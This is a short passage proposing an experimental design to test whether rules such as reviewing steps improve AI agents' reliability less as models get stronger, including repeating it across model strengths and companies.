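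An experiment like this would isolate the effect of rules much better than the history of science can. Because it holds the model constant, researchers would have to repeat it with a weaker and a stronger model to learn whether better models need the rules less. If a reviewing rule raised reliability by 20 points among the weaker agents and by 2 among the stronger ones, that would support the view that scaffolds will become unnecessary, while a gain of 20 points in both groups would count against it. Researchers would also have to test models from several companies, because 50 populations built on one model could all respond to a rule in the same unusual way.
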